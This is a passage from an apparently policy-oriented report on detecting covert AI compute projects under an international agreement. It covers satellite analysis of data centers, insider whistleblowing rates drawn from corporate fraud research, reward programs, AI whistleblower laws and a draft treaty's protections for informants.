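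Under Bohn's proposal to punish silence, an engineer who hesitates for a month has already committed a crime, and so has a reason to stay silent. An amnesty for people who report late would remove much of this problem.

### What outside analysts see of data centers

Analysts outside government already do the part of societal verification that requires no insiders. Epoch AI's public database of data centers started in November 2025 with 13 large US sites holding about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 15 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates coverage of 46 percent for early December, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

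The search usually starts with public information, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched satellite images of the county. They found a large area of freshly cleared land, with buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. Some discoveries are accidental. While looking for a Meta data center in a business park, the analysts came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

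From above, an AI data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. The analysts recognize it by the combination of cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. They then use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

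The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI's analysts estimate the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

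The method also works in China, at least for a site whose owner has not tried to hide it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of IT power. The estimate is based on company disclosures as well as satellite images.

Outsiders can also catch false or incomplete statements about a site they know. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives an example. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. Satellite images from earlier that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. The discrepancy may partly reflect what Khazna meant by "steel structures."

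The other example is xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Permits were available for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 by April 2025. After the public complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. This is close to how societal verification should work under a treaty, because outsiders compared a site with its paperwork, found a violation and got the company to change course. But they already knew the site's location and the limit, and the turbines stood outdoors.

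Analysts have much more trouble finding sites that nobody has told them about. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because even very large ones can look too generic. Smaller data centers may occupy ordinary commercial or industrial buildings. Clouds can block the view, and recent high-resolution images can cost thousands of dollars each. Satellites that detect heat may eventually help. One launched in March 2026 can resolve details as small as 3.5 meters, but researchers still need to study how useful it is for finding data centers.

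Even at a known site, images of the finished building don't show the chips or what the chips are doing. Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who uses a data center, because the contracts between AI companies and the owners are often secret. Some of Amazon's buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Permits help in places that publish them, but publication practices vary widely between countries, and a government running a covert project can withhold its own permits.

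These limits affect the three reference scales very differently. This kind of search cannot detect the small project. At 14 megawatts, the medium project is far below the 50 to 100 megawatts at which the Federation of American Scientists starts calling a data center hyperscale, so it could probably be hidden in an existing industrial building. The 13 sites in Epoch AI's original database were on average about 19 times as large as the medium project.

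The large project would be hard to miss if it were all in one place. Epoch AI puts the Huawei site at 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. This implies that Colossus 2 has around 1.2 million H100 equivalents, slightly more than the large project's one million. A state could avoid such a conspicuous site by spreading the chips over a hundred medium ones, but it would then need more builders, technicians and cover stories, and it would be harder to train a single model on all the chips together.

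### Whose data centers people look for

Analysts decide where to look, and their choices affect who trusts the results. Al-Sayed (2022), in *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control*, criticizes the belief that more transparency will almost surely protect the world from nuclear danger. She argues that states have co-opted some of today's prominent efforts to serve US and Western interests, and that these efforts do little to reduce the danger.

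*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* describes how this can happen without anyone falsifying evidence. Most of the analysts and resources are in the United States and Western Europe. Governments there express concern about an adversary, analysts buy satellite images of its facilities, news media publish the results, and politicians call for an investigation. This raises further questions, and over time the adversary's secrecy starts to look like proof of guilt.

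Selective searching leaves violations by the searchers' own side undiscovered. It also gives the accused state an argument for dismissing the evidence, and that argument may persuade neutral governments, even though a hidden data center violates the agreement no matter who finds it or why they were looking.

So far, the public record on AI data centers is not biased against America's rivals. Epoch AI's database consists mostly of US sites, since an open country with searchable permits is easier to study, and its analysts accept smaller sites abroad to balance the coverage. But the pattern that Al-Sayed criticizes could develop here too. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite monitoring particularly for less transparent countries, and names China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. An agreement could reduce the problem by paying for analysts in several countries and giving them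 all the same images.

### Which of Rotblat's premises hold for AI

Rotblat's argument depends on features of nuclear weapons that AI research only partly shares. The table applies four of his premises to the reference scales. The researcher numbers are those assumed for the scales, and the verdicts are judgments.

| Premise | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violation of this size is dangerous | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
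| It needs many specialists | No (14 researchers) | Partly (200) | Yes (2,000) |
| Outsiders can spot the site | No | Unlikely | Likely, unless the state splits it up |
| Colleagues would notice who is missing | No | Perhaps | Yes |

Societal verification is helped by the fact that the most dangerous AI projects have many witnesses. Training a frontier model on 100 hidden chips would take years, whereas a few hidden bombs can threaten a city. Rotblat's argument fails for a small project that starts with a capable model or finds a method others can use at scale, because such a project can commit a serious violation with almost no witnesses.

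Potential witnesses also need to recognize a violation. Mian and colleagues cite a list of activities that are purely or strongly associated with nuclear weapons programs, such as milling plutonium into spheres. A machinist told to do this would have good reason to be suspicious. AI research has few such clear signs, because permitted and forbidden experiments can use the same chips and much of the same code. An AI agreement would therefore have to explain its limits clearly enough for an engineer to know when a project crosses them.

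Rotblat could also count on a widespread fear of nuclear war. It is less clear how many people fear AI research in the same way. The 1,300 employees who asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development suggest that some insiders would sympathize with an agreement. But signing a letter is much safer than exposing an employer or a government, and a covert project would avoid hiring people who had signed.

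Secrecy in AI research would also make a register of scientists harder to use. Rotblat expected abolition to close or convert the weapons laboratories and end legitimate secrecy in research, so a physicist who stopped publishing would stand out. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, and an agreement might encourage more secrecy, since Scher's catalog includes measures to stop dangerous algorithms from spreading. A researcher who stops publishing may have joined a covert project, taken an ordinary industry job, or stopped to comply with the agreement.

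Job changes would be more informative than publications, and the top AI companies have few enough technical staff that a professional body could track them. But if the register recorded only departures, the medium project's hiring could easily look like normal turnover. The register would also have to record where people went, so that investigators could look for a group of specialists whose new employers could not explain what they were working on.

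## How often insiders report wrongdoing

Someone who realizes that their employer is running a covert project can report it, leave quietly or carry on working. Nobody has measured how often such employees report, because there is no list of secret AI projects to study. The best measurements come from corporate fraud, which also depends on insiders keeping quiet. The record of leaks and resignations at AI companies is shorter and more anecdotal.

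### The insider's decision

An insider has reason to report when the expected gains are larger than the expected losses. One way to write this is:

$$C + S + b\,(V + R) > i\,(J + P + F)$$

On the left, $C$ is the relief of having acted on one's conscience, and $S$ is any penalty the person avoids by not staying silent. $V$ is the value they place on stopping the project, and $R$ is the reward. $V$ and $R$ both depend on $b$, the chance that someone believes the report and acts on it. On the right, $J$, $P$ and $F$ are the losses from a ruined career, prosecution and harm to family, and $i$ is the chance that the employer identifies the person. Few people would calculate this, but listing the terms separates the things that a reporting system can change. For example, an anonymous channel lowers $i$, but it may also lower $b$, because investigators can't easily ask an anonymous source more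 questions.

Most of the terms change when the violator is a state:

| Term | A company commits fraud | A state runs a covert project |
|---|---|---|
| Conscience | Investors or taxpayers lose money | The project may seem dangerous, patriotic or both |
| Penalty for silence | Accomplices may face charges | The state may punish disclosure instead |
| Chance of being believed | A regulator can demand documents | Other governments may have no access |
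| Reward | A share of what the company pays | Someone other than the violator probably has to pay |
| Chance of being identified | The employer can search its own systems | Security services can also watch phones, travel and contacts |
| Career | The person may have to leave the industry | The state can block other jobs and foreign travel |
| Prosecution | Unlikely if the report is lawful | Prison, as in Vanunu's case |
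| Family | Lost income, harassment | The state can threaten relatives |

The losses grow and most of the gains become less certain. The exception may be $V$, because an insider who fears a catastrophe could care far more about stopping an AI project than an accountant cares about stopping a fraud. But $V$ also depends on what colleagues do. If 500 people know about a project, each can hope that someone else will take the risk, so the chance that any one person reports may fall as the project grows.

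### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, removed the weak ones, and read about 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed the fraud. Employees did in 17 percent of cases, industry regulators and the media in 13 percent each, auditors in 10 percent, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, in 7 percent.

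In these figures, the economists credit whoever set the exposure in motion. For the energy company Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the media called the whistleblower, because the scandal was already coming out. They concede that employees may have secretly tipped off some of those credited, so employees' true share could be higher.

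Employees also hear about fraud through their normal work, while outsiders have to look for it. Access to inside information made people 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. But this advantage disappeared when the economists gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, and the media's share rose to 24 percent. Outsiders seem to put in more effort when the case is big. Other states would presumably do the same if they suspected a large covert project.

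The 17 percent is a share of the frauds that came to light, so it isn't the chance that employees will expose a given fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many frauds stay hidden. It uses the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, after which Andersen's former clients faced extra scrutiny that made their existing frauds more likely to surface. If those clients had cheated about as often as other companies, the extra frauds found among them indicate how many go undiscovered elsewhere.

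The economists conclude that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud each year. The true detection rate may be lower than a third, since the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds too.

Multiplying the two results suggests that employees expose about 6 percent of large corporate frauds ($0.17 \times 1/3$). This is rough, because the two estimates come from different studies. It is also possible to work out a reporting rate, the probability that one person who knows about a violation exposes it in a given year, by guessing how many people know about a typical fraud and how long it lasts. If ten employees know about it for two years, the reporting rate is about 0.3 percent:

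$$1-(1-0.057)^{1/20} \approx 0.003$$

If 50 employees know, the figure is about 0.06 percent. Both headcounts are guesses, but any plausible number would give a result far below the share of people who said in Rotblat's 1958 poll that they would report.

### What money and responsibility change

The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Insiders in healthcare can expect such a reward because the government pays many of the bills, while insiders in other industries usually can't. Among the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, employees exposed 41 percent of those in healthcare and 14 percent of those in all other industries.

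The economists tested three other explanations. Rewards might attract more false accusations, but healthcare had a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits. Employees might be more alert in regulated industries, but regulation had no detectable effect. Healthcare companies might have flatter hierarchies, which would let more employees see what executives do. Employees did expose fewer frauds in industries with more layers of management, but the difference between healthcare and other industries remained. The hierarchy finding suggests that insiders would be less likely to expose covert state projects, which are likely to have many layers and strict limits on who sees what.

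*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides stronger evidence on rewards, using appeals court decisions that increased whistleblowers' financial incentives under the False Claims Act. After these decisions, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated them for longer and joined a larger share of them. A larger share also ended in a settlement. These results suggest that the money did not mainly attract opportunists, whose lawsuits should have lowered both shares.

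Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only 30 percent of the lawsuits in their sample ended in a settlement. They acknowledge the concern that rewards trigger many claims without merit.

Rewards may also prevent some violations. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes a study by a researcher named Lee, who found that U.S. state versions of the False Claims Act made accounting fraud 7 percent less likely at companies exposed to them. The SEC's reward program had a similar effect. A 7 percent reduction is modest, and people running a government project have less to fear from a foreign reward program than executives have from a domestic one.

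Giving professionals clear responsibility for detecting wrongdoing may also help expose it. Auditors exposed 6 percent of the frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample before the Enron and WorldCom scandals and 24 percent afterward, when a new standard had given them more responsibility for detecting fraud. The scandals probably also made auditors more alert, which would explain part of the increase. By contrast, the economists found no evidence that new legal protection for employees had any effect. An AI agreement might therefore gain more from telling auditors at declared data centers exactly what to look for than from a general promise to protect whistleblowers.

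Some insiders report to protect themselves, and avoiding legal liability seems to have been a motive in 35 percent of the cases with a named employee. Scher proposes that five or more employees from different divisions of a declared organization regularly sign statements that no restricted research is active or planned. This could make use of the same motive, because an employee who signed a false statement would have a personal reason to worry that someone else would tell the truth first. In a covert state project, however, the government that ordered the research might also write the statements.

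### The SEC's reward program

Scher recommends the SEC's whistleblower program as a direct model for rewarding people who expose covert AI projects. The program has existed since 2010 and pays people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Whistleblowers normally get the full 30 percent if that amount is unlikely to exceed $5 million and they did not take part in the violation, delay unreasonably in reporting it or interfere with their company's internal reporting system.

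By September 2024, the SEC had awarded over $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, according to the National Law Review. Awards over the next two years brought the total to more than $2.4 billion. The figures below are for fiscal years, which end in September.

| Fiscal year | Tips received | Tips from two prolific individuals | Total awards | People awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | Nearly $600 million | 68 |
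| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | Over $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | Over $60 million | 48 |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | No figure | Over $158 million | 65 |

The 2026 numbers come from the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). Totals vary a lot because a few awards are very large. A single award of almost $279 million made up almost half of the 2023 total, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2023* (2023).

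The number of tips is a poor measure of how many insiders come forward, because the same two individuals sent the SEC thousands of tips in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* (2024) reports that without those two, tip numbers were roughly flat or slightly declining from 2022 to 2024. Even without their tips, the SEC received about 300 tips in 2025 for every person it rewarded, though the awards mostly concern tips from earlier years. It also refused awards to 275 people that year.

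Artificial intelligence may make it harder to sort tips. Jarvis (2026) reports in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* that whistleblower attorneys attribute a surge of tips to AI, although they expect some of those tips to produce good cases. If two people can send 12,000 tips in a year, a state that wanted to flood the system could easily send more.

The SEC program also depends on collecting money from the violator. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower helped investigators understand complicated transactions and find key witnesses, but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money by the time it made its decision. This could be the usual outcome under an AI agreement, since a state that hides a data center is unlikely to pay a fine when someone finds it. Other states would have to set aside money for rewards in advance.

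### What happens to people who report

Dyck and colleagues found that 82 percent of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. Many also reported having to move to another industry, and often another town, to escape harassment. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed wrongdoing at Xerox, predicted that his client would never work in corporate America again.

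But the 82 percent refers to very few people. The economists looked closely at 27 cases of employee whistleblowing, and the whistleblower stayed anonymous in 37 percent of them (45 percent in the manuscript's introduction). That leaves about 17 named employees, of whom about 14 suffered consequences. The cases were also prominent ones at very large companies.

In a 2019 paper on lawsuits under the False Claims Act, Dey and colleagues found milder career consequences and concluded that whistleblowers seem adequately compensated. In a later summary, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos put the expected payment at about $140,000. Both groups could study only people who had spoken up, and those who stayed silent may have expected worse.

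Some AI researchers have far more to lose than $140,000. Meta reportedly hired the head of Apple's AI models team in 2025 for tens of millions of dollars a year, according to *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), a newsletter from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies. Someone paid $10 million a year earns $140,000 in less than a week. Most people on a covert project would earn much less, but a reward large enough to persuade a technician might mean little to a leading researcher.

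Dyck and colleagues suggest that employees best protect their reputations by changing jobs as soon as possible without blowing the whistle. Covert projects may lose some of their most uneasy staff this way. Investigators who could later find and interview them might learn more than they would from anyone still inside.

### Why a state project may differ

People probably report fraud more often than they would report a state's secret project. A fraudulent company usually hires its staff for ordinary work, and most of them never agreed to break the law. A state can vet people before telling them anything, and intimidate them afterward.

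Employees also tend to raise a problem inside their company first. About 75 percent of those who received SEC awards in fiscal 2021 had done so, according to figures the AI Whistleblower Initiative quotes. Half of the whistleblowers in Dey and colleagues' 2019 sample had also reported internally first. In a covert project, reporting to a manager first would warn the violator, and the insider could lose access or be imprisoned before anyone outside had heard about the project.

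Other differences could make insiders more likely to reveal a covert state project than a fraud. Many frauds need only a few people, who may also profit from them, while a large covert project would need thousands, most of whom would get little beyond a salary. Foreign intelligence agencies would also be looking for sources and could offer them money or a way out of the country. Investors have no equivalent of these agencies. A person can also help expose a state project without becoming a public whistleblower, for instance by answering a foreign official's question. Dyck and colleagues would not have counted such help as an employee exposing a fraud.

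The fraud figures are probably too high for a small project with carefully vetted staff in a country with a powerful security service. They could be too low for a large project that an open country staffed quickly from commercial laboratories. Reporting rates in these two cases may well differ by more than the difference between 0.06 and 0.3 percent, so an estimate for covert projects needs a wide range.

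### What insiders at AI companies have disclosed

Employees of AI companies had little protection for speaking out when their concerns first became prominent. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI said it would not take anyone's equity and released most former employees from the promise.

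The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce such agreements against people who raise concerns about risks, and to give employees an anonymous way to reach company boards and regulators. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail.

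A year later, reporting channels were still hard to judge from outside. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared the whistleblowing systems of leading AI companies and called on all of them to publish their policies. An employee who can't find out who will read a report, or what happens next, has trouble estimating $b$ or $i$.

In 2025, some insiders spoke openly about working life at AI companies. Tijmen Blankevoort, a researcher who was leaving Meta, wrote a 2,000-word essay about fear and unstable teams in its AI division, and more than 100 employees contacted him in support. Calvin French-Owen published a mostly positive account of OpenAI after he left. Neither claimed to expose a hidden violation, but their accounts show that insiders in this field will describe their employers publicly when the legal risk is low, and that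 many colleagues may silently agree with one person who speaks up.

A case from China is closer to what a verification authority would need. In 2025, a self-described Huawei employee alleged anonymously on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that a team at the company had taken models from Alibaba and DeepSeek and passed them off as its own. The employee also said that colleagues had trained one model on bad data to remove traces of its origin.

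Outside researchers had some technical evidence for part of this. HonestAGI compared one of Huawei's Pangu models with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B and found a correlation of 0.927 between their parameters. Comparisons of similar models usually don't exceed 0.7. Huawei acknowledged only that it had referred to open-source code, and called this common practice.

If the account is genuine, an employee of a major Chinese company was willing to expose how it had misrepresented its research. The author seems to have been angry that this team got away with shortcuts while another struggled to train models from scratch on Huawei's own chips. They still hoped those chips would one day match Nvidia's, so an insider can be loyal to the country's aims and still expose an employer. But accusing the Chinese state of violating a treaty would be much more dangerous than accusing a company of copying its rivals,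 as this account did, and other governments could not have confirmed an anonymous post without evidence of their own.

### How long two secrets lasted in 2026

One case from 2026 gives a sense of how quickly secrets come out of AI companies. Intrusions involving Google's Gemini took place in May and stayed out of public view for about four months. Google confirmed them in September, after a press report.

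The other secret was a business decision. On September 28, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because of safety concerns. The news came out before the planned release, so the secret probably lasted weeks rather than months.

Even these delays could be too long under an agreement. The medium project would need about four months to repeat the training of the largest Llama 3.1 model, so a press report after four months would arrive after the model had been trained, though perhaps before the project had used it much.

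Leaks from AI companies are weak evidence about how well a classified program could keep a secret, because nobody can count the secrets that didn't leak. Even when something does leak, the public often can't tell how many employees knew about it or whether the source was an employee. Without this information, researchers can't calculate a reporting rate from a list of leaks.

Information also spreads more freely inside AI companies than it would in a classified program. French-Owen wrote that everything at OpenAI ran on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and that employees could start projects without much permission. Several teams built prototypes of the same coding product, Codex, without coordinating. Many people therefore hear about work that isn't theirs and can describe it to a journalist with little risk of prison. A classified program would restrict what each person could see,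 keep phones out of the building and threaten to prosecute anyone who talked.

A covert team that works quickly could also finish something important before any of its members had decided whether to report it. The team behind Codex had about 17 people, nearly as many as the small covert project, and went from its first line of code to a public launch in seven weeks.

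## Legal protection, rewards and asylum for people who report

Law can change what an insider risks or gains by reporting. A ban on retaliation protects the insider's career, immunity removes the threat of prosecution, a reward adds an incentive, and asylum can protect the insider's family. In December 2026, the laws that dealt with AI provided some of these measures for people who reported a company, but they did very little for someone who wanted to tell another country about a government's secret project.

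### What AI laws protect today

California has the most detailed rules. Its AI safety law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Among other duties, it requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents and not to mislead the public about catastrophic risks. SB 53 builds on an older state law that protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a superior. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this protection therefore covers any employee who reports a developer for breaking SB 53's rules.

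Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a danger that breaks no law. The danger must be a "catastrophic risk," meaning a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from one of a few causes, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. These employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

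An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, and the employer then has to prove that it acted for other reasons. The state can also fine the employer, but only up to $10,000 per violation. Contractors get no protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior. An employee's relatives aren't protected either. The Institute for Law & AI considers this a strong deterrent to reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where couples often both work in AI.

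SB 53 applies only to developers that have started training a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. At 40 percent of top speed, the medium covert project would need about nine and a half months to reach that number, and the small one almost 80 years. SB 53 would therefore not cover a company that ran only a small covert project. Its employees could still use the older law if the agreement's limits had become part of domestic law.

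New York has a similar law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier New York State Senate bill had a section on employees' protections and rights, but the final law has no whistleblower protection, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes. Anyone can report a critical safety incident through a public channel, but the state doesn't have to review these reports, and a hidden cluster that has hurt nobody usually wouldn't count as an incident. The law also gives no private right to sue over violations.

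The EU's AI Act extends the union's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes. These rules come from a 2019 directive that protects contractors, suppliers and relatives as well as employees. People can report to their employer or a national authority and go to court over retaliation. But the directive does not override national laws on classified information, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

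The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a federal bill that Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss. If the employer retaliated, they could win their job back and twice the pay they had lost. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's main concern is that severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage employees from speaking, and 22 groups have backed the bill. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, and IFP was urging Congress to pass whistleblower protections that August.

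The table below applies these laws to a hidden cluster. The entries are judgments about how each law would probably work.

| Law | A company hides the cluster from its government | The government hides its own cluster | The employee tells an international authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53 and the older law) | Protection, if hiding it is illegal | Little or none | Not a listed recipient |
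| New York (RAISE Act) | A reporting channel at most | None | Not a listed recipient |
| European Union | Protection, if it breaches the AI Act | Little or none | Generally no protection |
| US federal bill | Probably protection | Unclear | Not a listed recipient |

The second column is so weak partly because lawmakers wrote these laws to regulate companies. California and New York both exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A covert project that a president had approved could fall under that exclusion, even if it violated an international agreement.

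### When reporting is a crime

Telling a foreign or international body about a classified project can lead to prison. The draft treaty gives examples from US nuclear law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 punishes unauthorized disclosures with fines and imprisonment. It also makes certain nuclear information secret by default, even if a private company produces it (the "born secret" doctrine). Other disclosures can amount to treason, which carries more severe penalties.

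The draft restricts the spread of dangerous AI research, citing the born-secret doctrine as a precedent, and these restrictions could expose whistleblowers to prosecution. Article VIII forbids states to share prohibited research, so national laws would probably make it a crime to pass on the code of a banned training method, even though that code may be an engineer's best evidence of a violation. Article X forbids criminal action against whistleblowers, but a state could argue that Article VIII obliges it to punish them. The agreement should state which article takes priority.

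Sharing unclassified information can be risky too. US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign person as an export, which requires a license. An engineer who described an unclassified chip design to an inspector from another country might break these rules.

Nuclear treaties do not exempt informants from secrecy laws. According to the draft, nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the international inspection system would protect informants from retaliation by their government unless their country's own law did so.

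### What Article X would promise

Article X of the draft treaty tries to fill this gap. It covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with relevant information, as well as relatives and close associates who help them or are in danger because of the report. Whistleblowers must act in good faith and provide credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. This includes hidden chips, undeclared data centers, banned research, false declarations and any other activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction.

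Good faith and credible information are separate conditions, and an honest engineer might meet only the first. The article does not define "credible" or specify what happens to someone who makes an honest mistake. California has a similar problem. An employee can use a company's anonymous channel in good faith, but is protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause cannot claim this protection if their identity leaks.

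States would have to protect whistleblowers from dismissal, blacklisting, threats, violence, imprisonment, visa cancellation and restrictions on movement. Non-disclosure agreements could not block a report. A state that mistreated a whistleblower would violate the treaty, and the Executive Council, its governing body, could order extra monitoring, take away AI hardware or call for sanctions. But the United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could judge a complaint against itself. A state already hiding a cluster might also think it had little more to lose by imprisoning the person who reported it.

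Under the draft, the verification authority would run confidential channels, allow anonymous reports, and reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. Another paragraph of the same article seems to contradict this by requiring the authority to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, this would send a Chinese engineer's report to the Chinese government. Even without a name, the report could expose the engineer if only a few people knew the details. The agreement would need to exempt whistleblower reports from this rule.

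States would also have to offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, supply travel documents and arrange safe transit. The 1951 Refugee Convention already covers people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted," but the draft treaty suggests that states may need to amend or supplement it so that people who report AI violations clearly qualify.

The draft cites two US precedents. A 1949 law allowed the admission of up to 100 defectors a year and their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. Those numbers would be more than enough for the few people likely to report a covert project. But both laws let the United States choose people whose knowledge it wanted, while Article X would also oblige states to accept a technician whose only useful knowledge was of one violation.

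The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, has a second version of the article, *Article X*, with nearly identical whistleblower clauses. In this version, a majority of the council can approve an inspection, while the paper's version requires consensus. This difference could matter more to a potential whistleblower than any of the protections, because few people would risk prison to make a report if the accused state could veto the inspection.

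### Channels for people under surveillance

These promises don't help someone who can't reach the authority safely. In a RAND paper that examines this problem, Baker and colleagues describe three ways of learning about violations from people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Interviewees may reveal a violation by accident when their answers conflict. Better lie detection would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing it, because it could be abused. Whistleblower programs and interviews work best when the suspected state cooperates.

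Whistleblowers could not rely on encryption and anonymity networks such as Tor alone, because these protect a message as it crosses the internet but can't help someone whose computer the state has tampered with or whose screen a camera is filming. Baker and colleagues recommend visits to a building that the verifiers control. If only whistleblowers went there, the visit would give them away, so the state would have to send many relevant employees at regular intervals, for visits of equal length.

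Some companies in the AI supply chain have around 100,000 employees, so the visits would have to focus on the most relevant people. A state might leave out anyone it didn't trust, or send impostors. The verifiers could check the visitors against publication records and social media, test whether they have the knowledge their jobs require, and assess whether the claimed number of employees is plausible. An impostor could also tell the verifiers about the deception.

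Some groups of specialists are small enough for the verifiers to reach most of their members. Tampering with the logging hardware would probably require hardware security researchers. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that there are 100 to 200 of them in the United States, and another estimated that there are at least 200 in Europe.

Employees may also know something that contradicts an official declaration but not realize that it does. Baker and colleagues suggest letting them read the relevant declarations on a closely supervised computer. A representative of each side would be in the room, but neither could see the screen. The verifiers would take only a cryptographic hash of the files, to check that the employee had seen the same declarations the state had submitted elsewhere.

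Even if the state allows this system, it doesn't cover small projects, because Baker and colleagues designed it for projects that use thousands of chips for months. A state would also keep the staff of a covert project off the visitor list, so the visits are more likely to reach people at the project's edges, such as a technician who sent spare parts to the site or a manager whose best engineers left for an employer they wouldn't name. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programs and interviews as likely to be effective, partly because they have strong precedents. But the best-studied programs, like the SEC's, deal with companies that have no security service.

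### An engineer who suspects a hidden cluster

Suppose an engineer maintains the cooling system at a declared data center in a state that has joined the agreement. For several months, her managers have told her to send pumps to an address she doesn't recognize. A colleague who installed them there won't talk about it. She suspects an undeclared cluster the size of the medium project.

If a company in California owned the cluster and the agreement's limits were part of US law, she could report it to the attorney general and sue if her employer fired her. She would not have this protection if she were a contractor. In New York, she could use the public reporting channel, but she would have no safety incident to report. If the US government owned the cluster, officials might tell her that it was lawful and classified, and she could go to prison if she reported it abroad. An engineer in China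 couldn't use any of these laws.

She would have a better chance under Article X with the kind of visits Baker and colleagues propose. At her next scheduled visit, which lasts as long as everyone else's, she reads the list of declared sites and finds that the address is missing. She tells the inspectors the address, the dates of the shipments and the number of pumps. She has brought no files or photographs, so a search on the way in would find nothing. The inspectors can use the number of pumps to estimate how much heat the site produces, then look for other evidence.

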